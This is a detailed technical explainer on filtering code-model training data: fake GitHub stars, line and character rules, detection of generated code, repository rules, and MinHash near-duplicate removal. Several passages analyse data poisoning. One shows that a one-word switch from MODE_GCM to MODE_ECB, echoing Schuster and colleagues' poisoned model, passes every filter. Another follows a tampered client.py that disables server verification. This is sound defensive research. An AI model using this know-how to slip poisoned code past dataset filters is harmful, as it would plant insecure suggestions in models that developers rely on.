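| | Flagged by StarScout | Random comparison group |
|---|---|---|
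| Repositories no longer on GitHub | 90.42% | 5.03% |
| Accounts no longer on GitHub | 57.07% | 3.54% |

GitHub probably removed most of the missing repositories, since it acts against fraud and malware, but owners can also delete their own projects, and the data does not show who deleted each one. The high deletion rate is good evidence that the flagged repositories were unusual, but weaker evidence about whether each star was fake.

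He et al. also found malicious repositories that were still online after losing all their stars, and suspect that GitHub removes fake accounts without always checking the projects those accounts promoted. The team reported 130 phishing repositories, all of which were gone by August 2025.

Most of the flagged repositories were not serious software projects. About 84% were active for less than ten days. The names of the deleted ones suggest pirated programs, cryptocurrency bots and game cheats, and He and colleagues infer that most were malware in disguise. The team also read through several hundred of those still online. The largest groups were spam or phishing (131 repositories) and AI projects (96). Only 78 of the 18,617 appeared on GitHub's Trending page.

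These repositories targeted people who would download and run a file. The study did not look for attempts to poison training data, and it does not show that any have used fake stars. Repositories that disappear within days are also unlikely to be online when a crawler visits. The measurements do show that anyone who relies on star counts is using a number that people have manipulated thousands of times.

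StarScout ignores any repository with fewer than 50 suspected fake stars. PolyCoder's threshold was 50 stars, but among current datasets, *daVinci-LLM* requires only 10 and the fork rule in The Stack only five. A repository could pass these lower thresholds with a handful of fake stars and never appear in the StarScout study, so the study does not show how often this happens.

*Weaponizing the Commons* (2026) uses StarScout as one detector in a larger system for finding abuse on GitHub, with a labelled collection of 310 repositories and 82 accounts. *Adoption and Ecosystem Health* (2026), a study of open-source frameworks for building multi-agent AI systems, uses its own rule to flag suspicious stars. It flags a star that meets at least two of three conditions: the account is new, the account's profile is empty, and the repository gained at least 50 stars in the same hour. The study treats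 up to 5% of flagged stars as background noise and acknowledges that a project that goes viral can produce the same kind of burst.

### What a star count proves

A star count is the number of accounts that had starred a repository when the count was recorded. He and colleagues review earlier research, which found that star counts do not correlate closely with downloads or installations and do not predict whether a project is important or will last. Someone who bookmarks a project to read later adds as much to the count as someone who has used it for years, and neither has necessarily read the code.

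A star count applies to a whole repository and carries over from one version to the next. If a project earned 2,000 stars by 2023 and an intruder changed one of its files in 2025, the changed file is still in a repository with 2,000 stars. A star threshold therefore offers no protection against code planted in an established project, and the project's popularity makes the changed file more likely to be included.

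A star threshold does make it harder to get a new planted repository into the training data, because the repository must first collect stars. The more stars it needs, the more likely it is to leave a pattern that a tool such as StarScout can detect, so passing a higher threshold is somewhat better evidence that a repository was not planted. Higher thresholds also discard more honest code, and even a five-star minimum removed over two thirds of the SantaCoder data.

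A low star count is even weaker evidence of a problem with the code. More than 40% of the files in SantaCoder's base set came from repositories with no stars, and models trained with these files did better than models trained without them.

He and colleagues advise against using star counts alone for important decisions. They found that repositories with suspected fake-star campaigns have little activity of the kinds that are harder to fake, such as issues, comments and pull requests, so an auditor can learn more by checking these as well as stars. An auditor can also compare a repository's current star count on GitHub with the count from the 2025 crawl, which is stored in the third version of The Stack. If a repository had 300 stars then and has 12 now, GitHub may have removed the accounts that gave the missing stars.

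## Rules for files and repositories, and the removal of generated code

A star count applies to a whole repository, so it can't separate a project's source code from the data tables, build output and copied libraries stored beside it. Most pipelines therefore also test each file. These tests only count lines and characters, measure the share of characters that are letters, and search for a few telltale strings, so they are crude but fast enough to run on billions of files.

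OpenAI built the Codex training data in 2021 from Python files under 1 MB, removing files that had an average line length above 100 characters, had any line above 1,000 characters, had a small percentage of alphanumeric characters, or were probably machine-generated. BigCode reused the two line-length limits for StarCoder2 in 2024, and Hugging Face still applies them to The Stack v3.

### Limits on lines, letters and encoded data

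Lozhkov and colleagues describe the StarCoder2 rules in enough detail for an outsider to rerun them. The pipeline first removes files with more than 100,000 lines, which are likely to be data or generated code. It then removes files whose average line is longer than 100 characters or whose longest line exceeds 1,000. Nine formats in which long lines are normal, including HTML, JSON, Markdown and TeX, have a limit of 100,000 characters for the longest line.

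Letters must make up at least 25% of a file. Li and colleagues introduced this rule for the first StarCoder model after noticing that many files labelled as MATLAB held large tables of numbers. In a trial on a small sample, the rule wrongly caught a lot of real code in some languages, most of all Assembly, which uses many numbers and symbols. The team then checked the 25 file extensions with the most detections by hand and decided for each whether to apply the rule. StarCoder2 counts digits as well as letters for two assembly languages, and The Stack v3 does so for Assembly.

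Another rule removes files that contain too much binary data written as text. The pipeline searches for runs of at least 64 characters from the base64 alphabet (a common way to store an image or a program as letters and digits), and for sequences of eight or more hexadecimal bytes or Unicode escape codes. It drops the file if any match is longer than 1,024 characters, or if the matches make up more than half of the file. In base64, 1,024 characters hold only 768 bytes, so a handwritten program can be dropped because it stores one small icon in a string. The rule also removes some malware, because scripts that carry a hidden executable as text contain such strings.

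StarCoder2 has separate rules for data and markup formats. It drops text, JSON and YAML files with more than 512 lines to reduce repetitive training data. It keeps HTML pages only if they have at least 100 characters of visible text and that text makes up at least a fifth of the file. It keeps plain text files only if their name contains "requirement" or is on a short list that includes "readme" and "todo". The first StarCoder was stricter with JSON and kept only files of 50 to 5,000 characters in which more than half of the characters were letters.

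For The Stack v3, Hugging Face reused the StarCoder2 rules and adjusted the language lists to fit a newer release of the language detector. It also removed pointer files, the short text stubs that Git leaves in a repository when the real file is too large and is stored separately.

All of these rules depend on the pipeline identifying the language correctly. The first version of The Stack identified languages by file extension, but more than half of the files ending in `.sld`, for example, were XML. Li and colleagues therefore removed any file with an XML declaration in its first 100 characters, except in XSLT, which uses XML syntax. Since version 2, The Stack has instead inspected each file with go-enry, a port of GitHub's language-detection library.

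The volunteers who reviewed file extensions for StarCoder rejected 36 of 300 and lifted the long-line limit for 27. For StarCoder2, 15 annotators inspected about 1,000 more extensions and rejected 130. Their review removed 39 languages, including CSV tables and SVG images. BigCode kept extensions without inspection if they had no more than 1,000 files or made up no more than 0.5% of their language. The volunteers judged each extension from a sample of its files, so its acceptance does not show that anyone read a particular file.

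### Detecting generated code

Developers often store generated code in their repositories, but a model gains little from training on thousands of variations on the same template. The StarCoder2 pipeline therefore removes a file if go-enry marks it as generated or if its first five lines contain "auto-generated", "autogenerated", "automatically generated", "generated automatically" or "this file is generated".

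The phrase search only works if the generating program wrote a notice, put it near the top and used the expected words. It misses a notice that follows a ten-line licence header. It also misses the usual notice in Go projects, which begins "Code generated by", and leaves those files to go-enry. It wrongly removes a handwritten script that opens with the comment "Sends the automatically generated invoices". Neither test is aimed at code that a programmer accepted from an AI assistant, which usually has normal line lengths and no notice.

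Hugging Face warns in its documentation of the full Stack v3 corpus that the go-enry flag, too, "may be unreliable". The training set's documentation does not make clear whether the flag is used to remove files. It describes the filters as the same as StarCoder2's with minor adjustments, but its list of removals includes only the marker phrases. An auditor can settle this by looking in the training set for files that carry the flag in the full corpus.

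### Two files, rule by rule

Two invented files show how the rules work together. The first is an ordinary Python script of 120 lines and 4,080 characters that reads a table and writes an encrypted report. The second is a JavaScript library of 86,000 characters that has been minified, meaning a tool removed line breaks and shortened names so that web pages load faster. It has two lines, a 70-character copyright comment and the code itself.

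| Rule | Python script | Minified JavaScript |
|---|---|---|
| No more than 5 MB (The Stack v3) | 4 kB, passes | 86 kB, passes |
| No more than 100,000 lines | 120, passes | 2, passes |
| Average line no longer than 100 characters | 34, passes | 43,000, fails |
| Longest line no longer than 1,000 characters | 92, passes | 85,930, fails |
| At least 25% letters | 64%, passes | 57%, passes |
| No encoded string above 1,024 characters, and no more than half the file encoded | none, passes | none, passes |
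| No marker phrase in the first five lines | none, passes | none, passes |
| Not marked as generated by go-enry | not marked, passes | may be marked |
| Limits for HTML, JSON and other data formats | do not apply | do not apply |

The JavaScript file fails because of its layout. The developers' readable version of the same library, with normal lines and names, would pass every rule in the table, although it does the same thing when it runs. This is the right outcome for training, since a model should learn from the readable version.

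The line limits also remove some good files. If the Python script contained a 1,200-character database query on a single line, the pipeline would drop all 120 lines of the script, because it removes whole files and never trims them.

The rules don't detect the kind of change that poisoning research has studied. Suppose the Python script encrypts its report with AES in GCM, a mode that hides the content and detects tampering. If somebody replaces `MODE_GCM` with `MODE_ECB`, the weak mode that Schuster and colleagues trained a model to recommend, every number in the table stays the same because the two names are the same length. The comment-ratio and tokenizer filters from the SantaCoder experiment would also give almost identical results. Telling the two versions apart requires a tool that analyses what the code does, or perhaps a trained quality classifier.

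### How much the rules remove

Li and colleagues published file counts for each language in the StarCoder data after near-duplicate removal and again after the file rules. The later counts also exclude files removed for containing benchmark problems, so the rules alone removed slightly fewer files than the difference between the two sets of counts.

| Language | Files before | Files after | Files removed | Volume removed |
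|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 20,151,565 | 20,071,773 | 0.4% | 3% |
| C++ | 6,377,914 | 6,353,527 | 0.4% | 4% |
| Python | 12,962,249 | 12,866,649 | 0.7% | 6% |
| JavaScript | 21,108,587 | 19,544,285 | 7% | 54% |
| YAML | 5,282,081 | 3,995,948 | 24% | 87% |
| HTML | 9,533,367 | 3,299,965 | 65% | 80% |
| JSON | 17,012,912 | 4,751,547 | 72% | 98% |

More than 99% of files passed in Python, Java and C++. The rules mainly affected data and markup formats, removing up to three quarters of the files and nearly all of the volume. JavaScript fell in between because of minified libraries and bundles. The removed files averaged about 49 kB and the remaining ones about 3 kB.

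Some less common languages lost a far larger share of their files than Python did. Yacc fell from 25,775 files to 7,451, Standard ML from 48,995 to 19,630, and MATLAB from 967 to 93. Part of the loss probably came from extensions that the volunteers rejected and from files that their extension had assigned to the wrong language. A reader who wants to know how much Standard ML a model was trained on needs the figures after filtering.

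StarCoder2's rules removed more data than StarCoder's, most clearly in Go. The StarCoder rules removed 0.6% of Go files and 8% of their volume, while the StarCoder2 training set has 7% fewer Go files than its deduplicated source and 53% less volume. For C#, the share of files removed rose from 0.4% to 5%. StarCoder2's new test for generated code is the likely cause, because the StarCoder rules had no separate test for it and both languages have tools that write large source files into a project. Other differences between the datasets, such as the new rule on encoded data and the inclusion of unlicensed code, may have contributed. The StarCoder2 rules removed only 1.3% of Python files, reducing them from 56.93 million to 56.19 million.

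### Volume caps

Java seems to contradict this pattern. Lozhkov and colleagues list 154.28 million Java files after near-duplicate removal but only 62.27 million in the training data, a loss of 60%, even though the earlier rules had removed almost nothing from Java.

The cause is a cap on volume. Before assembling the training set, the team had 479.68 GB of Java and 277.25 GB of JavaScript, against 190.99 GB of Python. It reduced Java and JavaScript to 200 GB each to make the major languages more equal in size. The Python figure is almost the same as Python's final volume of 191.61 GB, which suggests that the team measured these volumes after applying the file rules. In that case, the rules cut Java from 548 GB to about 480 GB, and the cap removed another 280 GB. If the discarded files were of average size, the rules removed roughly 5 million Java files and the cap about 87 million.

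The same two steps reduced the JavaScript data in different proportions. The rules cut it from 1,115 GB to 277 GB, and the cap then cut it to 200 GB.

Lozhkov and colleagues call this step "downsampling" and give target volumes for it, but they don't state how they chose which files to drop. The usual method is a random draw. If they used one, each Java file that had passed the rules had about a 42% chance of staying. A random draw removes files planted by attackers and files written by honest developers in the same proportion, so the planted share of the Java data stays about the same. Choosing files by quality or popularity would act as a filter, but nothing in the description of StarCoder2 suggests that they did this.

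Caps for other formats are much tighter. StarCoder2 limited HTML to 100 GB and data formats such as JSON, XML and YAML to 8 GB, but kept 254 GB of Markdown because Markdown was expected to contain more documentation. The first StarCoder allowed only 1 GB each for JSON and YAML, enough for the model to learn the format without memorising the data. The Stack v3 sets a fixed budget for each of XML, HTML, JSON and JavaScript. Java is not named, so Java files must pass the rules but probably have no cap.

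Model size also affects the selection. For the two smaller StarCoder2 models, BigCode used only 17 widely used programming languages, plus some documentation and configuration formats, because it reasoned that languages compete for a small model's limited capacity. Only the largest model was trained on all 619 languages. Two models documented as using the same dataset can therefore have been trained on different files.

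### Per-language thresholds and vendored code

A single limit for all languages is easy to publish and check, but it fits some languages badly, as the letter rule did with Assembly. *Beam Model Technical Report* therefore sets limits for each programming language based on how the measurements are distributed within it. These limits cover minimum and maximum file size, minimum share of letters and maximum line length. Notebooks have separate limits, including one on how far the text can be compressed, which apply after the pipeline removes the saved output of each cell.

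The same team has evidence from web pages that uniform limits can do harm. It applied a standard set of web filters, at their usual thresholds, to the mathematics, science and code pages it had selected for training. The filters would have removed 80% to 88% of the tokens in each of the three groups. This result doesn't carry over directly to source files, but it shows how badly general limits can fit technical text.

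The Beam team explains its method for source code but doesn't list the resulting numbers, so an outsider can't work out how its rules would treat a given Python file, as they can with the StarCoder2 rules.

Its pipeline also removes files that the letter and line limits can miss. These include highly compressible files, in which the same content repeats many times, as well as subtitles, tables of measurements and the text formats used to load programs onto microchips. After filtering, it removes some of the files in overrepresented languages and some of those that development tools produce. This selection is deterministic, so a second run on the same data discards the same files.

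Beam also removes vendored code, which The Stack v3 only labels. This removes many old copies of popular libraries and can exclude a tampered library copied into an unrelated project, if the detector identifies the copy as vendored. It does not protect against tampering in the library's own repository, because the files there are original code.

### Rules for whole repositories

File rules can't distinguish a repository that holds a working program from one that holds unrelated exercises. This matters more now that developers train models on entire repositories at once. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, by Nvidia's Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026), describes a test for this distinction, designed for midtraining, a stage between pretraining and the later training that prepares a model to act as an assistant or agent. In this stage, their model reads up to 256,000 tokens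 at a time, enough for many complete repositories, and learns to predict code that depends on files it read much earlier.

The team started from the repositories in Nvidia's Nemotron 3 pretraining corpus and searched each code file for references to other files in the same project, such as Python imports or C includes. It kept a repository only if at least 20% of its code files contained such a reference. Many repositories failed because they were collections of scripts, exercises or snippets that never referred to one another. The threshold for Ruby was 10%, because the popular Rails framework loads files automatically and leaves few visible references.

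In the invented invoice project from the licence section, `main.py` might import `dates.py` while the other files import nothing. One of the three code files (33%) would then have a link, so the project would pass. A repository with a single code file always fails. Two of the ten repositories in the public preview of The Stack v3 have only one file left after filtering, so neither could pass.

The rule covers 14 languages. Singhal and colleagues left out Shell, R and Swift because parsing recovers few links between files in these languages. They also excluded markup and configuration formats. The selected data totals about 104 billion tokens. In each repository, the README comes first, followed by the other files in an order that keeps linked files close together. StarCoder2 had put files in random order, while DeepSeek-Coder, another open code model from 2024, had already sorted them by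 their imports.

It's hard to tell how much the 20% rule improves a model. Singhal and colleagues report gains on software engineering benchmarks from the complete data mixture, a fifth of which was repositories. The ablations they list vary the learning rate and the share of repeated pretraining data, among other choices, one at a time, but not this threshold. They also cite a 2025 study by Sapronov and Glukhov, which found that most of the benefit of repository-level training for code completion came from adapting to longer inputs rather than from how the files were put together.

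The structure rule makes it somewhat harder to poison training data with repositories of loose files. But links between files don't indicate whether the code is safe, so the rule does nothing against an intruder who changes one file in an established project and leaves the links intact.

Size limits on repositories differ widely. The Stack v3 keeps at most a million files per repository and randomly removes files from any repository larger than 1.5 GB, mainly to fit the file format in which Hugging Face publishes the data. Singhal and colleagues drop every repository above 2 million tokens, which is very roughly 6 MB of code. That excludes many large, well-known projects that a popularity filter would tend to keep.

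Both pipelines have separate rules for pull requests. To limit how much any one repository could contribute, the StarCoder2 team kept a pull request with 80% probability if it was the repository's only one, lowered that probability steadily to 10% for repositories with 1,000 pull requests, and kept only about 100 from any repository with more. Singhal and colleagues took pull requests only from repositories with at least ten stars, but they describe no star requirement for the complete repositories in the same training mixture. *daVinci-LLM* applied the same ten-star threshold to its own crawl.

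## Removal of near-duplicate files

The rules for files and repositories are applied to each file separately, so if one copy of a library passes, every identical copy does too. Removing the extra copies requires comparing files with one another, which is hard in a collection of several billion. Most pipelines first remove identical files, which takes little compute, and then look for files that differ only slightly.

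### Identical files

To find identical files, a pipeline computes each file's hash, a short code of fixed length that depends on every character in the file. Identical files have the same hash, and different files practically never do, so the pipeline can keep one file per hash. For the first version of The Stack, BigCode used the hashes that Git, the version-control program behind GitHub, already computes. Hugging Face uses the SHA-1 hash function for version 3 of The Stack, and Huang and colleagues used SHA-256 for OpenCoder.

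Deduplication alone removes most of the files collected from GitHub. *The Stack* reports that the repositories BigCode cloned held 51.76 billion files, of which only 5.28 billion were distinct, an average of about ten copies per file.

Comparing hashes doesn't show whether two files are similar. If one developer saves a file with Windows line endings and another saves it with Unix ones, the two hashes are unrelated. Many developers of early code models nevertheless looked only for exact matches. Ben Allal and colleagues list the methods used for seven of these models. The CodeGen and PolyCoder teams compared hashes. AlphaCode's developers ignored spaces and line breaks, and InCoder's compared only the sequence of letters and digits, so reformatted copies counted as identical. Only two teams on the list also looked for files that were similar but not identical. Google's PaLM-Coder team measured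 how many single-character edits separate two files, and the CodeParrot team used MinHash, which has since become the standard method. BigCode adopted most of CodeParrot's settings.

### Measuring overlap

Near-duplicate removal needs a number for how much two files have in common. The pipeline first cuts each file into tokens, which here are simply unbroken runs of letters and digits. It then collects every run of five consecutive tokens, called a 5-gram. The line `def net(amount, rate): return amount * rate` has seven tokens and therefore three 5-grams:

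```
def net amount rate return
net amount rate return amount
amount rate return amount rate
```

Each file becomes the set of its distinct 5-grams. The Jaccard similarity of two files is the number of 5-grams they share divided by the number of distinct 5-grams that appear in either file. It is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they share no 5-grams.

Suppose a file has 204 tokens and 200 different 5-grams, and a copy of it differs by one token in the middle. Five 5-grams contain that token, so the copy loses those five and gains five new ones. The files share 195 of the 205 different 5-grams found in either file, which gives a Jaccard similarity of 0.95.

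The pipeline could also compare sets of single tokens, as BigCode did for the first version of The Stack. This is simpler but discards token order. The lines `total = price * quantity` and `price = total / quantity` contain the same three tokens, so their similarity is 1 although they calculate different things. Comparing short runs of tokens preserves some of the order and makes such false matches rarer.

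### MinHash signatures

Computing the exact similarity of every pair of files is infeasible. The first version of The Stack had 317 million permissively licensed files before near-duplicate removal, which form about 50 quadrillion pairs. Pipelines therefore estimate similarity with MinHash. Made of Bugs' *Finding near-duplicates with Jaccard similarity and MinHash* describes MinHash as a common approach that OpenAI also used to prepare the data for GPT-3.

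MinHash uses a function to turn each 5-gram into a large, random-looking number. The pipeline records only the smallest number for each file. The probability that two files have the same minimum equals their Jaccard similarity.

Each 5-gram that occurs in either file is equally likely to have the smallest number. If both files contain the 5-gram with the smallest number, their minimums agree; otherwise, the file without it has a larger minimum. The probability of agreement is therefore the number of shared 5-grams divided by the number of distinct 5-grams in the two files together. For the file and its altered copy, that is 195 out of 205.

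A single minimum either matches between two files or doesn't, so the pipeline repeats the procedure with many different functions, usually 256. Papers often call these functions "permutations" because each one in effect shuffles the 5-grams into a new random order. The 256 minimums form the file's signature, which is the same size however long the file is. The share of positions at which two signatures agree estimates the similarity of the files. If the true similarity is 0.7, the standard error of this estimate is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 256), or about 0.03, so the estimate will usually fall between 0.64 and 0.76.

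### Bands and the chance of a match

Signatures make each comparison fast, but 50 quadrillion comparisons are still too many. Locality-sensitive hashing (LSH) avoids nearly all of them. The pipeline divides each signature into *b* bands of *r* numbers, called rows, and puts two files into the same bucket if all *r* numbers in a band agree. It flags only pairs that share a bucket in at least one band.

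The chance of this follows from the MinHash property. For two files with similarity *s*:

- All rows in a given band agree with probability `s^r`.
- At least one row in that band disagrees with probability `1 − s^r`.
- Every one of the *b* bands has a disagreement with probability `(1 − s^r)^b`.
- The pipeline therefore flags the pair with probability `1 − (1 − s^r)^b`.

For example, a pipeline might split 256 hashes into 32 bands of 8 rows and flag a pair of files if at least one band matches. At a similarity of 0.5, a single band matches with probability 0.5⁸, or 0.0039. The probability that none of the 32 bands match is 0.9961³², or 0.88, so the pipeline flags about 12% of such pairs. At 0.7, a single band matches with probability 0.058, and the pipeline flags about 85%.

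| Similarity | Chance that one band matches | Chance that the pair is flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.00007 | 0.002 |
| 0.5 | 0.004 | 0.12 |
| 0.6 | 0.017 | 0.42 |
| 0.7 | 0.058 | 0.85 |
| 0.8 | 0.17 | 0.997 |
| 0.9 | 0.43 | above 0.9999 |

The chance that two files share a bucket rises steeply around a similarity of `(1/b)^(1/r)`, which is 0.65 here. More rows per band (`r`) move the rise to higher similarities, and more bands (`b`) move it to lower ones. The rise is not a sharp cutoff, so a "threshold of 0.7" in a paper is the middle of the rise unless the pipeline also checks the similarity of each flagged pair. This check can discard flagged pairs whose similarity is only 0.5, but it can't recover the 15% of pairs at 0.7 that never shared a bucket.

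Huang and colleagues used 2,048 hashes in 16 bands of 128 rows. By the formula, a pair of files then needs a similarity of about 0.98 for an even chance of a match. They call their strategy aggressive, but if they ran this step as written, it catches only files that are almost identical. That would explain why it removed just 6% of the file volume once the exact copies had gone.

### From pairs to clusters

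A list of flagged pairs doesn't determine which files to remove, because one file may belong to many pairs. The AI chip maker Cerebras describes the usual solution in the manual for its data tools. The software treats files as points in a graph and links the two files in each pair. All files connected by a path of links form a cluster, or connected component. Many pipelines keep one file from each cluster.

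Two files in the same cluster can be less similar than the threshold, because other files link them. Suppose four projects each copied a different release of the same library. Each copy has 100 5-grams, and each later copy replaces 15 more of the original 5-grams with new ones. Neighbouring copies share 85 of 115 5-grams, a similarity of 0.74, while the oldest and newest share 55 of 145, or 0.38. At a threshold of 0.7, all four copies still form one cluster, and three of them are removed.

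BigCode used a gentler rule for the first version of The Stack. It kept a smaller group of files from each cluster, chosen so that every file in the cluster was similar to at least one kept file. Under that rule, at least two of the four library copies would remain, since no single copy is similar to all the others. The pipeline for the code model *aiXcoder-7B* (2024) uses the same rule.

Hashing can also produce false matches. Hugging Face's *the stack dedup*, the documentation of the deduplicated first version, describes removing them by recomputing the Jaccard similarity within clusters. Hugging Face also checks similarity for version 3 and claims "no false positives", but its documentation is inconsistent about when the check happens. A table of changes puts it after clustering, while the pipeline description puts it before clustering, on candidate pairs.

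The difference matters for the library example because all three links are genuine, so a check before clustering would approve them and still leave one cluster of four. According to the pipeline's description, the check also uses the similarity estimated from the signatures, which has the error calculated above, so a pair at 0.68 can pass as 0.7. Neither problem is serious for training, where losing an old version of a library does little harm, but the claim of "no false positives" is too strong.

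### Settings compared

BigCode has changed its similarity settings once, as the result of a small experiment. Ben Allal and colleagues clustered 200,000 Python files from The Stack under different settings and checked the clusters against the files' real similarity. With single tokens and a threshold of 0.85, about 20% of the matches were false. Longer runs of tokens reduced the false matches but missed more real ones, mostly pairs with only moderate similarity. The team also saw convincing duplicates at similarities as low as 0.65.

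The team chose 5-grams and a threshold of 0.7. Among pairs with a real similarity above 0.85, the share that the method missed fell from 35% to 24%. The new settings removed another 16% to 20% of files. Because the team was short of time, it ran them on data already processed with the first version's procedure, so the results show the combined effect of both passes.

| Pipeline | Compared units | Similarity threshold | Hashes |
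|---|---|---|---|
| The Stack v1 | single tokens | 0.85 | 256 |
| *aiXcoder-7B* | not stated | 0.85 | 256 |
| SantaCoder, second pass | 5-grams | 0.7 | not stated |
| StarCoder2 | 5-grams | 0.7 | not stated |
| OpenCoder | 5-grams | not stated (16 bands of 128 rows) | 2,048 |
| The Stack v3 | 5-grams | 0.7 | 256 |

*Large-scale Near-deduplication Behind BigCode*, a post about the engineering of this step, lists The Stack with 256 hashes, a threshold of 0.7 and 5-grams. These are the later settings, which remove more files than the ones used for the first version's deduplicated data.

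With the original settings, BigCode removed 38.6% of the permissively licensed files and 53.7% of their volume. The volume figure may be too low. In the table behind it, C++ lost nearly half its files but only 4% of its gigabytes, leaving 185.60 GB. Lozhkov and colleagues later reported 50.89 GB for the deduplicated C++ in the first version. Changes to the licence list and opt-outs could explain some of the gap, but are unlikely to explain a more than threefold difference.

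Version 3 compares files across all languages at once, while version 2 compared them only within each language. The older method would have missed a match between a header file that the language detector labeled C in one project and a slightly different copy that it labeled C++ in another. Near-duplicate removal cut version 3 by only 13%, from 113.7 TB to 99.3 TB, compared with 52% for version 2, from 67.5 TB to 32.1 TB, even though searching across languages should remove more files.

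At least three things may have contributed. The version 3 crawler skipped most forks, which are a common source of near-duplicates. The check on candidate pairs also reduces false matches. Finally, *Fresh Data for Coding Models* reports that a bug made version 2 discard more files than intended. The article does not describe the bug, and the published sizes do not show how much each cause contributed. Because of the bug, an auditor cannot treat a file's absence from version 2 as evidence that the dataset kept a close copy.

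Finding near-duplicates requires a central index of the whole collection, unlike applying a line-length rule. Ben Allal and colleagues needed about ten hours to process 42 million Java files with ordinary parallel processing and less than 40 minutes on a distributed system. Small collections can be processed on a laptop. *MinHash Deduplication on Common-Crawl Web Text*, a tutorial for the data-processing tool Daft, handles 100,000 web pages this way in under four minutes.

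The method does not cover very short files, because they have too few tokens to compare. BigCode dropped files with fewer than 10 tokens from the first version. Hugging Face leaves files with fewer than 5 tokens out of the index for version 3 and assigns them no cluster.

### What deduplication gains

The clearest evidence that near-duplicates harm a model comes from BigCode's 350-million-parameter Python models, each trained for 235.9 billion tokens. Identical files had already been removed from the training data of every model. The table gives the pass@100 scores in percent.

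| Python training data | HumanEval before | HumanEval after | MBPP before | MBPP after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All licences | 36.67 | 44.00 | 53.59 | 61.00 |
| Permissive licences only | 27.21 | 37.00 | 44.99 | 54.69 |

The gains of 7 to 10 points are large for a change that only removes data. Scores for a single attempt also rose, for example from 10.99 to 13.94 on HumanEval for the model trained on permissively licensed code.

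Test problems in the training data probably don't explain the gain from near-duplicate removal. BigCode discovered after training that 336 files in the permissive set included HumanEval prompts, and 292 of them remained after near-duplicate removal. The leaked problems should have given more help to the model trained without near-duplicate removal, but that model scored lower. BigCode also retrained both of its deduplicated models without the leaked files, and the scores moved by one to three points, some up and some down. This gives a rough idea of how much such results vary by chance, and the gain from deduplication is much larger.

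Repetition in itself can't explain why duplicates do so much damage, because the models trained without near-duplicates saw each remaining file more often, roughly twice as often in the permissive case. Deduplication makes the repetition more even. In raw GitHub data, a model may be trained on hundreds of slightly different versions of one popular file and see another file only a few times. *The Stack* cites earlier work by Hernandez and colleagues, who found that repeating even a small portion of the training data can hurt a model considerably, perhaps because memorising the repeated text uses up part of its capacity.

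The evidence covers small models and Python, and BigCode called for tests on larger models and other languages. The extra deduplication pass on SantaCoder's data brought smaller gains, as one would expect after the first pass had removed most of the duplicates.

### Files or whole repositories

Removing near-duplicate files one at a time can leave a project incomplete. If a small application contains a copy of a popular library, the pipeline may delete the copy, and the application's code then refers to missing files. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2024) wanted their model to learn how the files of a project fit together, so for *DeepSeek-Coder* they joined all the code in each repository into one text and removed near-duplicates among these texts. Each repository was therefore kept or removed as a whole. They explain this choice but do not report testing it.

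Huang and colleagues compared removing near-duplicate files with removing near-duplicate repositories on 485.8 million Python files from 11 million repositories. The file-level method left 32.74 billion tokens and the repository-level method left 99.47 billion. The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each version, and the file-level model did clearly better on HumanEval and MBPP. They show the scores only as curves, as in their star experiment.

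Most of the additional text was repetition. About 52 billion of the 99 billion tokens were in files that exactly matched another file, and a further file-level pass would have removed 68 billion. Such repetition can remain when whole applications are compared. For example, two applications might each contain 200 files of their own and the same 100 library files, all of similar length. They share 100 of 500 distinct files, so the similarity of their joined texts is about 0.2. This is below any reasonable threshold for duplicates, so the library stays in the data twice, and across GitHub it may stay thousands of times.

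Huang and colleagues concluded that teams should remove exact copies first and then near-duplicate files. They also tried removing repeated chunks within files and saw no benefit. Their case against repository-level removal is strong for the tasks they measured, but those tasks, from HumanEval and MBPP, require only single short functions. Guo and colleagues hoped repository-level removal would help with code that depends on other files in a project, which neither benchmark tests.

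BigCode and Hugging Face remove near-duplicates file by file, then regroup the remaining files by repository for training. The number of repositories that stay intact depends on which copy of each duplicated file the pipeline keeps.

### Which copy survives

To preserve repository context, Lozhkov and colleagues prefer the copy from the repository with more stars and forks, and use the latest commit date to break remaining ties. Suppose 50 other projects have each copied all 200 files of a library. Choosing a copy of each file at random would leave about four files in the library's own repository and scatter the rest across the 50 projects. Choosing by stars keeps all 200 together, normally in the library's own repository.

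Deduplication that keeps the copy from the most-starred repository does not always keep the original. If a project with 50,000 stars includes a library that has 3,000, it keeps the project's copies of the library's files and removes the ones in the library's own repository.

For version 3, Hugging Face breaks ties in stars and forks by permissive licence and then by repository age. OpenCoder's pipeline used stars and the latest commit. An early creation date is a better sign of the original than a recent commit, because people copy code that already exists. GitHub also records a repository's creation date itself, whereas commit dates come from the committers' computers.

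The later criteria decide many cases. A large share of GitHub's repositories have no stars and no forks, so two copies in obscure repositories often tie on both. The pipeline then keeps the copy with a permissive licence. If a student publishes a script without a licence and a classmate copies it into a repository with an MIT licence file, the pipeline keeps the classmate's copy and labels the code as permissively licensed.

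Using stars to choose which near-duplicate to keep also benefits security. In an invented example, the owner of an unknown repository, `weekend-app`, copies `client.py` from a popular library, `webfetch`, and changes one word, so that the program no longer checks the identity of the servers it connects to. Like the file in the earlier calculation, `client.py` has 200 5-grams, and the similarity of the two copies is 0.95.

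| File | Repository | Stars | Similar files in the dataset | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `client.py`, check switched on | `webfetch` | 4,800 | the copy in `weekend-app` | kept |
| `client.py`, check switched off | `weekend-app` | 0 | the original in `webfetch` | removed |
| `report.py` | `weekend-app` | 0 | none | kept |

With 32 bands of 8 rows, the pipeline is almost certain to flag the two versions of `client.py` as a pair. It puts them in one cluster, keeps the one with 4,800 stars, and removes the unsafe copy without checking what the changed word does. Any other altered copy would be removed in the same way, unless its repository had more stars than the library. Widely copied code from popular projects therefore has some protection against tampered copies.

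The owner of `weekend-app` wrote `report.py` from scratch, and it resembles nothing else in the dataset, so the tie-break never applies to it. A star threshold would have excluded the file, but without one it enters the training set if it passes the licence check and the file rules, whether or not it is harmless.

The protection also depends on the popular repository being sound. If an intruder changes `client.py` in `webfetch` itself, the altered version has the 4,800 stars, so the pipeline keeps it and removes the older, safe copies that other projects still hold. A popular project under a copyleft licence may get no protection. In the documentation for version 3, the licence check comes before near-duplicate removal. If that check removes copyleft files, the original is gone before the pipeline can compare it with its copies.

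According to a reply on Hugging Face's discussion page for version 2, the pipeline removed near-duplicates before applying the other quality filters. It therefore used star counts to choose which copy of a file to keep before checking whether that copy would pass the other filters. If the most popular copy contained one line of 1,100 characters, the pipeline would keep it, discard the neatly formatted copies, and then drop the remaining copy because of the long line, leaving no version of the file in the training set.

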